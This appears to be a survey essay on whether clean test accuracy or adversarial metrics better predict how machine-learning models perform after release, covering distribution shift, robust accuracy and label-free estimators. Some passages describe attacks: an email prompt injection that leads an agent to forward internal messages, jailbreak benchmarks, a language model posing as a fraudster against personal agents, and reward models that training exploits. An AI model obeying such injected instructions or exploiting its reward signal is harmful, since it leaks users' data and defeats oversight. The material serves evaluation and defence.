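# Clean accuracy and adversarial metrics as predictors of how models hold up in deployment

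## What the scores measure and how a predictor is judged

Developers usually judge a machine-learning model by testing it on data kept out of its training. For an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one category on a fixed list, the test might be ten thousand photographs from the same collection as the training pictures. For a language model, it might be a few hundred questions with known answers. The model's score is the share of correct answers, and people choosing a model tend to treat that score as a forecast of how it will do in use.

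A model's test scores can fail to predict how it performs after release, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner, customers write in a dialect that was rare in the training text, or somebody tries to make the model fail. Researchers disagree about which measurement, taken before release, best predicts performance in these conditions. Some hold that ordinary test accuracy is the best single guide. Others prefer to measure how well the model performs under attack, and a third group would test it on a sample of the inputs it will receive in deployment. Most of the relevant measurements come from image classifiers, but the same question arises for language models and for agents, which are language models that can read files, browse the web and take actions for a user.

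### The scores

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on unmodified held-out test data from the same source as the training data. Write f for the model, x₁ to xₙ for the test inputs and y₁ to yₙ for the right answers, and let 1[…] equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. Then

clean accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

which is a plain average, with every input counting the same. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe a public leaderboard whose top entry at the time had a clean accuracy of 92.23% on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories. For a language model, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, gives a comparable figure: Mythos 5.1 was right on 89.9% of the questions in a test of social bias where the text contains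 enough information to settle the answer. The definition fits language models a little loosely. Their training data is a huge mixture of web pages and other text, so whether a set of questions comes from "the same source" is partly a matter of opinion, and "clean" mostly means that nobody has tampered with the questions.

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it is later used on. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, express this as P_tr(X,Y) ≠ P_te(X,Y), meaning that inputs X and answers Y occur together with different probabilities in training and in testing. Their image example is a classifier that learned mostly from photographs and then has to recognise paintings. They also list a text dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, in which contradictions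 often contain negation words. A language model that has learned to rely on "not" and "never" will do worse on text where those words don't help identify contradictions. Shifted accuracy is calculated with the same formula as clean accuracy, but on the shifted test data.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes natural from synthetic shifts. A shift is natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, such as new photographs gathered to replicate an old test, and synthetic if someone edited existing images to test robustness. By this definition, added noise, blur, simulated fog and an attacker's alterations are all synthetic.

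An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered on purpose to make a model fail. The best-known image case involves road signs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology guide from the US standards agency NIST, cites altered images that led a classifier to label stop signs as speed limit signs. The language-model case in Anthropic's document is a prompt injection, in which an email contains hidden instructions for an agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent also forwards the messages.

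An attack's result means little unless the attacker's limits are specified. An attacker allowed to replace a picture of a stop sign with one of a speed limit sign would always "succeed", but this would show nothing about the model's robustness. A threat model sets these limits, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the attacker aims to cause any wrong label, knows the model completely, and may change each pixel by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, a limit meant to keep the true label the same.

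For agents, a threat model has to describe the attacker's goal and access more than how far an input may be changed. Anthropic reports results on a benchmark that the testing company Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes. The attacker wants an irreversible harmful act, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending money. The attacker does not write the user's request but can plant text in material the agent will read, and gets 1, 10 or 15 attempts. Gray Swan took the 1,804 attacks from public competitions against other models, keeping those that worked on many of them, so this attacker has not studied the model under test and is assumed to know much less about it than the attacker in the image leaderboard.

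Robust accuracy puts the threat model into the formula. Let A(xᵢ) be the set of versions of input xᵢ that the threat model allows, including xᵢ itself. Then

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over x′ in A(xᵢ) of 1[f(x′) = yᵢ]

Robust accuracy is also an average over inputs, but an input contributes 1 only if the model is right on every permitted version of it, and 0 otherwise. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) expresses this as the probability, over inputs, that the model predicts correctly under all permitted changes. Because the unaltered input is one of the permitted versions, robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) states this in terms of error rates and notes that robust error equals clean error when the permitted change is zero.

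The gap between the two scores can be very large. The leaderboard model with 92.23% clean accuracy had a robust accuracy of 66.56%, so it classified about a quarter of the test images correctly only when they were unaltered, even though it had been trained to resist attacks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of models with clean accuracies between 84% and 92%, reports that the only one without such training classified 0 of 10,000 inputs correctly under attack.

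These figures are estimates that set an upper limit on the true figure, because researchers can't check every permitted version of an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, each with up to 17 permitted settings. Researchers instead run particular attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack finds more failures and so lowers the limit, which is why *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes its result as a tighter limit.

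For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the share of tasks on which the agent resists every attempt. In Gray Swan's test, the attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time, so the agent's resistance to those attacks was 99.0%. This too is an upper limit, since other attack texts might have worked. Unlike the image formula, this measure doesn't require the model to do its task correctly. An agent that ignored its inbox would score 100%, whereas a classifier gets no credit for an image it mislabels without an attack.

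Attack success rate is the share of attacks that succeed. For a classifier with 100% clean accuracy, it equals 1 minus robust accuracy, as *RobustBlack* (2024) notes. Otherwise, it depends on which images are counted in the denominator. If attackers only target images that the model classifies correctly, the rate is (clean accuracy − robust accuracy) / clean accuracy, which for the leaderboard model is (92.23 − 66.56) / 92.23, or 27.8%. Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% would give 33.4% for the same model and attacks.

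With language models there is a further trap, because the same attack can fail once and succeed on the next try. Fable 5.1's rate was 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for fifteen. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name misleads: the rate normally gives the fraction of the attacker's goals that were met, however many attempts each one took. If a request draws a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

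1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack success rate is close to meaningless without the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because of a published comparison in which a new method scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method had 392 responses to pick from for each request and the older method had one. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

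### What "robust in deployment" can mean

People use "hold up in deployment" to describe at least three different properties: good average performance on the inputs a model receives, resistance to someone searching for failures, or a low chance of even one severe failure over the whole period of use.

Suppose an agent handles a thousand emails a day and gets 98% of them right, with nearly all its mistakes harmless, but on one ordinary email in a million it sends private data to a stranger. If each input independently has probability q of causing a severe failure, the chance of at least one such failure in N inputs is 1 − (1 − q)^N. Over a year of 365,000 emails, that chance is about 31%, even though failures this rare have almost no effect on the agent's average accuracy. An attacker can also try different wordings until one reliably makes the agent leak data, then send that wording every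 day, however rarely it would have turned up by chance.

Ordinary testing measures average performance well but is poor at finding very rare failures. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but over a billion inputs in use, the chance of at least one is about 63%. This is one of their reasons for attacking a model even where no attacker is expected. If a capable adversary tries to make the model fail and cannot, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either.

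The argument holds only within the permitted set. A painting of a dog is not within 8/255 of any photograph of a dog, so a model could resist every permitted change to its photographs and still be useless on paintings. Failure under attack also doesn't imply failure in deployment. An attack shows that a bad input exists but doesn't estimate how often it will occur, so the model may run for years without receiving it.

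The leaderboard that Croce and colleagues describe uses "robustness" for two different measures. It ranks models on attacks by the worst case for each image, and on corruptions such as noise and blur, where there is no attacker, by average accuracy over corruption types and severities.

Much of the dispute about predictors arises because each side has a different property in mind. Defenders of clean accuracy are mostly thinking of average performance over the inputs a model receives, while people who put adversarial metrics first are mostly thinking of the attacker or of a single unacceptable failure. Both can be right, since they are making claims about different properties. Developers already separate these properties to some degree. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) has separate headings for fixed tests of known risks, behaviour during training and deployment, and adversarial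 auditing. The second heading includes deployment simulation, which replays a representative sample of past user conversations with a new model to estimate how often it will misbehave after release.

### Testing a predictor

Testing whether one score predicts another takes many models. Researchers usually measure each model's clean accuracy, robust accuracy and any other score under study, then compare these scores with accuracy on shifted data across the models. Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) did this in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* with more than 31,000 image networks and 172 pairs of original and shifted datasets.

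Correlation across models measures how closely the points fall along a straight line when each model's outcome is plotted against its score. Rank correlation depends only on the order, and equals 1 whenever the model with the higher score always has the higher outcome, even if the relation is curved. Neither measures how far each model's predicted outcome is from the actual one. Someone picking the best of five models needs only the order, but deciding whether any of them is good enough to release requires predicting the outcome itself.

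A score may correlate with shifted accuracy merely because both rise with clean accuracy, which makes clean accuracy a confounder. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate after the shift, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost 5, and its small lead owes much to its higher starting accuracy. They therefore measure how far a model's shifted accuracy exceeds the level expected from its clean accuracy, which they call effective robustness.

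The same idea can test whether a score adds information about the outcome beyond clean accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts shifted accuracy from clean accuracy. For each model they take the residual, which is the difference between its actual and predicted shifted accuracy. They then compute the rank correlation between the residuals and a second score, such as robust accuracy. If the second score adds no information beyond clean accuracy, that correlation should be near zero.

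Five invented models show how these measures can give different results. Each model's shifted accuracy is exactly 20 points below its clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is exactly 50 points below its clean accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| B | 75 | 55 | 25 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 30 |
| D | 85 | 65 | 35 |
| E | 90 | 70 | 40 |

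Clean accuracy ranks the models perfectly, and its correlation and rank correlation with shifted accuracy are both 1. But it overestimates every model's shifted accuracy by 20 points. A hospital that required more than 75% accuracy in use would approve C, D and E on their clean scores, and all three would fall short. Subtracting 20 points would fix the forecast, but finding that correction requires measuring at least one model on the shifted data, and a different shift may need a different correction.

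Robust accuracy also has a correlation of exactly 1 with shifted accuracy, but it adds nothing to a prediction made from clean accuracy. The line "shifted = clean − 20" already fits all five models exactly, which leaves no error for robust accuracy to explain. A paper could truthfully report the correlation and conclude that adversarial testing predicts performance in the field, even though clean accuracy alone predicts it just as well.

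The example is symmetrical, though, because the line "shifted = robust + 30" fits just as well, and clean accuracy adds nothing after that regression. Data like these cannot show which score is closer to the cause of good performance. Researchers put clean accuracy into the regression first because nearly everyone already has it and it takes little compute, so the practical question is whether an attack is also worth running.

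Robust accuracy adds to the prediction only if some model departs from the line and its robust accuracy reflects that departure. Suppose model C had a robust accuracy of 45 instead of 30, and a shifted accuracy of 66 instead of 60. C would then lie 4.8 points above the fitted line and each of the others 1.2 below it, and the ordinary correlation between these residuals and robust accuracy would be about 0.65. This understates what robust accuracy adds, because most of its variation is still shared with clean accuracy. If we also regress robust accuracy on clean accuracy, the correlation between the two sets of residuals is exactly 1. Wenzel and colleagues compare residuals with the raw score, so a metric that closely tracks clean accuracy can look somewhat less informative in their test than it is.

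## The case for clean accuracy

Clean accuracy is usually the first score a developer computes, and its defenders think it deserves that place. Measuring it takes one run of the model over labelled inputs and requires no threat model or attack, so a stronger attack cannot later lower the result. It is also hard to inflate on a fresh test set, because developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. The defenders' main argument is about ranking. They expect a model that beats another on the ordinary test to beat it on later data too, including data from a somewhat different source.

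In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) concedes the usual complaints about benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compete, that researchers may overfit to them through repeated use and that many results do not transfer to the real world. In an essay of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt still defends benchmarks because model rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". An accuracy of 80% on one dataset does not carry over even to a similar one, but the ranking of the models mostly does.

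One of Hardt's examples is ImageNot, a dataset that researchers filled with noisy pictures from the web and matched to ImageNet only in size. ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories, was the main test of image classifiers in the 2010s. When the researchers trained the best-known ImageNet designs from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. This is evidence about designs, but a hospital buys a trained model and cannot retrain it for each new scanner. It needs to know whether trained models keep their order when only the data change.

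### Two rebuilt test sets

The current form of this view comes from a series of image experiments between 2019 and 2022. In the first, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original procedures as closely as they could (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

For CIFAR-10, the researchers drew 2,000 new pictures from Tiny Images, the larger collection that the original dataset came from, and matched the mix of search keywords within each category. Two of the researchers, both graduate students, did the labelling that paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 photographs from Flickr, uploaded at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, looked at grids of 48 pictures and selected those that showed the target category.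 At least ten workers judged each picture. The grids included some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could measure how often workers selected those and then choose new pictures with a similar selection rate.

Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the drop was equal to about five years of progress. The models' ranking barely changed. The ranks below are out of all the ImageNet models in the experiment.

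| Model | Old test (%) | New test (%) | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1 | 65.3 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

Clean accuracy can't reliably rank models whose scores are very close. The two models that swapped places at the top were 0.4 points apart on the old test and tied, to one decimal place, on the new one, where each score has a margin of error of about a point. But AlexNet, 26 points behind the leader, was too far back to overtake any other model.

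Recht and colleagues then fitted straight lines to the scores, in per cent:

CIFAR-10: new = 1.69 × old − 72.7

ImageNet: new = 1.11 × old − 20.2

Both slopes are above 1, so an extra point of accuracy on the old test came with more than a point on the new one. By 2019 researchers had been tuning models against these test sets for about ten years. If the later models had improved only by fitting those particular pictures, their advantage over earlier models should have shrunk on new pictures, but it grew. Recht and colleagues allow that tuning could have lowered every model's accuracy on new pictures by about the same amount, which their experiment would not detect. However, there is also evidence against overfitting from outside image classification. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred Kaggle competitions, where entrants could check a public ranking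 repeatedly but the final ranking came from data used only once. Comparing the two rankings gave little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The most likely cause of the fall is the choice of pictures. Recht and colleagues made three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same pool, all with correct labels. In the version described so far, workers had selected the average picture 73% of the time, close to the 71% for original ImageNet pictures, and accuracy fell by 11.8 points. With pictures that workers had selected 85% of the time, it fell by 3.2 points, and at 93% it rose by 2.1. This choice, which few readers of a paper would notice, moved the average score by 14 points, yet in all three versions the models' scores on the new and original tests lay close to a straight line.

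According to the blog post *train test split* (2025), Recht later concluded that test sets are extremely hard to overfit but that nobody can use them to predict performance on new data. The post argues that this goes too far, because a test set that closely mirrors the deployment environment can predict performance there very well. Recht's own 14-point swing supports his conclusion if "performance" means the level of accuracy, but the ranking of the models held.

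### Few models beat the trend

If clean accuracy largely fixes shifted accuracy, a method that is supposed to make models robust has to beat the line to earn the name. Taori and colleagues checked this with 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. In symbols, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is clean accuracy, acc₂ is shifted accuracy, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that ordinary models reach when their clean accuracy is x. Take Recht's ImageNet line as β. A model with 80% clean accuracy should then get 68.6% on the new test, and if it gets 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points.

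Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 ordinary models, then looked at 86 models whose makers had tried to improve robustness, for instance by training on attacked or distorted images. These methods gave little or no effective robustness on natural shifts such as the rebuilt ImageNet test.

The main exception was training on larger and more varied data. On the rebuilt test, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories instead of 1,000 scored 2.1 points above the line, and one trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 points above it. These gains are small for so much data, and not every large dataset produced one. A network trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored 0.23 points below the line. Quantity alone does not seem to raise a model above the line. When the researchers cut the number of ImageNet training pictures by factors of up to 32, accuracy dropped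 but effective robustness on the rebuilt test did not change. Variety may explain the gains, although the experiments did not isolate its effect.

The result also depends on the shift. On a set of sculptures, paintings and other renditions of ImageNet objects, some models with extra training data beat the line by as much as 29.1 points, and a combination of two methods for distorting training images beat it by 11.2.

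A model can beat the line without being the better model. On a test that takes the worst prediction from a run of neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist attacks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But among ResNet-50 networks, a common design, the attack-trained versions were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those worst frames than the same network without such training. Their clean accuracy was low, so the accuracy predicted for them was also low, and they beat that prediction. Taori and colleagues therefore ask for a gain over both the line and the untreated model.

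### The line on a probit scale

A straight line through raw accuracies can't hold everywhere, because accuracy can't go below 0% or above 100%. Recht's ImageNet formula predicts that a model scoring 100% on the original test would score 90.8% on the new one, and that a model scoring 0% would score −20.2%.

The probit transform removes these limits. It turns an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, namely the point, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the curve to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1, and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches near the ends, so going from 98% to 99% counts for slightly more than going from 50% to 60%. If Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve to the left of z, the probit of an accuracy is Φ⁻¹(accuracy), and the line becomes

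Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + b

Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this form on more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). The table gives some of their fits. R² is the share of the variation in probit-scaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A second rebuilt CIFAR-10 test | 0.997 | 1,060 |
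| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from ImageNet in the same ten categories | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test pictures with simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | Recht's rebuilt test | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife cameras, after ImageNet training | Cameras in new places | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 0.536 | 63 |

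On the CIFAR-10 shifts, classical methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by its closest match in the training set, fall on the same line relating clean accuracy to shifted accuracy as modern neural networks. Stopping training early, or using as little as 1% of the training data, moves a model along that line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that on shifts like the rebuilt tests, every model trained in the standard way on the original data lands within one percentage point of the line. Exceptions can be built deliberately, such as a model that ignores its input and guesses half the time, so the pattern describes the models people actually make, rather than all possible models. It also fails on some data, including tissue slides from a hospital whose slides were not in the training data.

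A fitted line makes forecasting simple. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, report a = 0.946 and b = −0.309, from 50 models. ResNet-152 has a clean accuracy of 78.3%, and the probit of 0.783 is 0.782. Multiplying by 0.946 and subtracting 0.309 gives 0.431, and the share of the bell curve to the left of 0.431 is 66.7%. Recht and colleagues measured 67.0%. (The slope is now below 1, where the raw ImageNet slope was 1.11, because the probit scale stretches the clean scores, which are nearer the ceiling, more than the shifted ones.)

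Where accuracy on shifted data rises linearly with clean accuracy, the model that does best on the clean test is also the best choice for the shifted data. In a wider comparison, Wenzel and colleagues also found clean accuracy to be the best single predictor in general.

### Why a line can arise

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which the line follows from the geometry. The inputs in each of two categories form a round cloud in d dimensions. The clouds have the same spread σ and are centred on μ and −μ. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the midpoint, perpendicular to a unit vector θ. Its clean accuracy is Φ(θ·μ/σ), so the probit of that accuracy is θ·μ/σ, the distance from the boundary to a cloud's centre in units of σ.

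The shift then multiplies the centre by α, pushes it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiplies the spread by γ. Putting the new centre and spread into the same formula gives

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/γσ) · θ·Δ

Only the last term could scatter the models. But in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any fixed one, so θ·Δ is typically about 1/√d, or about 0.003 with the 100,000 dimensions used in the simulation by Miller and colleagues. That leaves a line with slope α/γ. The slope there was 0.7, so a classifier at 97.7% on clean data would drop to 91.9% and one at 84.1% would drop to 75.8%.

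The argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier. This is roughly true when a new camera causes the shift, but not when an attacker studies the model and chooses Δ to hurt it, so Miller and colleagues do not expect the line to cover adversarial examples. Training on outside data can break the condition in the model's favour if those data contain information about the shift. The clouds must also keep their shape. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.93 when the noise varied in the same pattern as the images and 0.44 when it was equally strong in every direction.

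This model's line has no constant term, however, whereas the fitted ImageNet line has an offset of −0.309. An earlier sketch by Recht and colleagues does produce one. In it, each picture has a difficulty, each model has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(s − difficulty). If difficulty follows a bell curve with mean m and variance v, the model's accuracy over the whole test is

Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

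The probit of accuracy is therefore a linear function of skill on any such test, so the scores on two tests lie on a straight line when plotted against each other. A harder test, with a higher m, lowers the line. This result depends on skill being a single number that is the same for old and new pictures. Recht and colleagues present this model as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

### Finding the slope

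Forecasting accuracy under a new shift requires the line's slope and offset for that shift, and a good fit on one shift does not determine them for another. Baek and colleagues report fits for two independent rebuilds of the CIFAR-10 test set, both with an R² of 0.999. For a model with 95% clean accuracy, one line gives a shifted accuracy of about 88% and the other about 84%. The usual way to fit a line is to label a sample of the new data and run several models on it. A hospital that has done this already knows how its own model performs on that sample, so the line is useful mainly for models it hasn't tried.

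Baek and colleagues found a way to estimate the line without labels. Two models agree on an input if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so measuring agreement requires only the inputs. For many pairs of neural networks, plotting agreement on the shifted data against agreement on the clean data gives a line whenever plotting accuracy does, and the two lines have nearly the same slope and offset. Nobody has fully explained this pattern. It does not follow from accuracy falling on a line, and the two lines don't match for older methods such as random forests.

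The simpler version of their method starts by measuring how often each pair of models agrees on the clean data and on the unlabelled new data. The user fits a straight line to the probits of these agreement rates to get a and b, then applies them to the model's clean accuracy. For the rebuilt ImageNet test, the line has a slope of 0.972 and an offset of −0.274. This predicts an accuracy of 68.7% for ResNet-152, which is 1.7 points too high but much closer than its clean accuracy of 78.3%. A refined version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the new data. Its average error was 1.1 points on one rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, 3.9 on the other and 2.1 on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but about 5 on the hospital slides and the wildlife cameras. Agreement does not fall on a line for those last two datasets either, which gives the user some warning that the estimates may be less accurate.

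Later tests found label-free estimates less reliable. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran ten estimators on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they computed the rank correlation between estimated and actual performance, and they counted an estimator as effective if this exceeded 0.7. The agreement method was effective on 20 datasets, more than any other estimator. Its correlation was 0.991 on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures and 0.996 on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but 0.508 on the wildlife camera images. On the hospital slides it was −0.637, and on chest X-rays of ill women, a group on which models tend to do badly, it was −0.530, so in both cases models with higher estimates tended to perform worse.

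Most of the estimators did poorly when the test set was a group that breaks a pattern in the training data. On each of the three such datasets, at most one of the ten estimators exceeded 0.7. In one collection of celebrity photographs, most blond people are women, and models trained on it confidently classify blond men as not blond. Yu, Li and colleagues suspect that this confidence misleads the estimators. Measuring agreement between networks does not avoid the problem, because networks that have learned the same shortcut will agree even when they are wrong. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes the weakness to relying only on evidence from the model under test, and proposes consulting a second model with broader training.

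Even the claim about order is weaker for language models. Hardt points out that they train on so much of the web that nobody outside the developer, and perhaps nobody inside, knows how much of a test appeared in a model's training data in some form. A worse model may score higher because it trained on more material resembling the test. Hardt proposes giving every model the same extra training on the task before comparing them. Many language-model benchmarks also combine scores from many tasks into one ranking, and on popular ones, adding a few weak models can change the order of the models at the top.

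## The case for reporting adversarial metrics first, or alone

Clean accuracy measures how well a model performs when nobody is trying to fool it. Many researchers in security and AI safety therefore want developers to report results under attack first. Some would lead with robust accuracy or attack success rate and keep clean accuracy as a supporting figure. A more extreme proposal is to leave clean accuracy out.

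The moderate version has well-known supporters. Woodside and Hendrycks (2022), in a post for the series *Pragmatic AI Safety*, call adversarial robustness necessary for worst-case reliability and warn that better accuracy on familiar data does not necessarily bring it. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, goes further in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), arguing that many plans for making advanced AI safe will fail if the models they rely on are easy to exploit. Carlini and colleagues consider any evaluation of a defence fundamentally flawed if it includes no attempt to defeat that defence, but their checklist also includes reporting clean accuracy.

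Hardly anyone argues in print for reporting adversarial metrics alone. The practice appears mainly in leaderboards and headlines. Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* leaderboard, for example, ranked language models on 1,000 human-written prompts designed to draw harmful responses, until the company retired it in January 2025.

### When the attacker chooses the inputs

Clean accuracy weights each kind of input by how often it occurs in the test data. Write w(x) for the share of a model's traffic that consists of input x, and y(x) for the right answer. Accuracy in use is then

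Σ w(x) · 1[f(x) = y(x)]

Using clean accuracy as a forecast assumes that w will resemble the test data. But attackers choose w for their own messages, and will put all of it on inputs the model gets wrong. Once a spammer has found one message that gets past a filter, the filter's accuracy on other mail doesn't protect against it. Evaluators therefore need to measure how hard such an input is to find, by searching for one.

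This argument depends on attackers having a motive. Carlini and colleagues list several who do, including spammers, malware writers and advertisers who want to get past an ad blocker. They are less sure about altered road signs, since few people stand to profit from confusing a self-driving car. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) says that researchers who study a threat model on security grounds should offer at least one realistic scenario for it. Public chatbots easily meet that requirement because people constantly try to jailbreak them, or get them to do things their developers trained them to refuse. One success can also matter a great deal. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, a single alleged jailbreak, limited to cybersecurity, led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after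 its launch.

The same reasoning counts against robust accuracy, which is also an average. The attacker in that formula chooses how to alter each picture in the test set, but not which pictures to attack. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the inputs that are easiest to attack. An attacker who can also choose the picture will use one of the other 10%. The paper compares this with research on attacks that reveal whether a person's record was in the training data. Early studies averaged the attacker's success over all records and so underestimated the risk, and later ones targeted the most exposed records. The paper's own audit likewise looks for the worst failures, and rates a failure as more severe when a smaller alteration causes it.

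### Saturated scores

Clean accuracy can also stop distinguishing between models. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected published scores for ordinary image classifiers and found that the best score on CIFAR-10 had been 99.50% since 2020. The median was 98.90%, so half the listed models were within 0.6 points of the top. Adversarial scores have much more room to improve. The 98 attack-trained CIFAR-10 models in the same study averaged 53.4% robust accuracy, and the best reached 75.3%. Carlini and colleagues made a similar point in 2019, when machines were already close to human accuracy on many tasks but an attacker could often reduce them to random guessing.

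Adversarial scores can bunch together too, at the bottom of the scale, and someone choosing between two ordinary classifiers then learns very little from them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) scored a large collection of image models under two attack protocols. Under the milder one, the average score was 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.11. Under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that the RobustBench leaderboard uses, the average was 0.04 with a standard deviation of 0.03. A few attack-trained models still scored between 0.6 and 0.7 under AutoAttack, roughly 20 standard deviations above the average. When the paper combined this score with other qualities in an unweighted ranking, those models took all of the top five places.

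### Systems that search for each other's mistakes

FAR.AI's essay gives a reason for adversarial testing that doesn't depend on a human attacker. Developers often use one model to train another. For example, a reward model learns to predict how people would rate a piece of text, and developers then train a language model to write text that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model also gives high scores to some kinds of bad output, training will tend to steer the language model toward them. The essay reports that reward models do give high scores to gibberish, which is why developers add a penalty that keeps the language model close to its starting point.

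A reward model could thus be right about nearly all ordinary text and still be a bad guide for training, because training moves the language model towards the text the reward model is wrong about. The risk depends on how directly the helper model's judgement shapes the main model. The essay rates it as high where a learned reward drives the training, and lower for training by imitation of human examples and for tools that only check the finished model.

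The essay's main evidence that such weaknesses may persist in stronger systems comes from the board game Go. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. Letting KataGo look further ahead before each move stopped an early form of the attack, but a later form still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions. This weakness was not apparent from KataGo's results against normal opponents.

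Since then, language models have become attackers themselves. *Multimodal-SEA* (He, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used one to play a fraudster in 608 simulated tasks against personal AI agents, which handle messages, payments and files for a user. The fraudster changed its approach after refusals and could request forged images, documents and websites to support its story. It succeeded in 7.1% to 34.5% of tasks, depending on which of the seven agents it targeted.

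Image defences have improved since FAR.AI's essay, which cited a leading defence with 74% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 43% under attack. By 2024, the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's study had 78.8% clean accuracy and 62.1% under attack, with the same limit on alterations. The essay gave a subjective estimate of 35% for the chance that nobody ever solves adversarial robustness. Robust accuracy on slightly altered photographs is only loosely related to the problem with reward models, where the search can reach any possible text. A more direct test would be to train a model against the reward model and have people judge its outputs.

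### A target that general progress does not move

Another argument is about incentives. If a safety score goes up whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. To test how often this could happen, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into one capability score for each language model. On many of the safety benchmarks it examined, the models came in the same order as they did on capability.

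More capable models scored higher on older adversarial tests made up of tricky text and hard photographs, but they were no better at resisting jailbreaks or computed alterations to images. To improve on the jailbreak and image-alteration tests, developers have to work on resisting attacks, which is what supporters of adversarial metrics want them to do.

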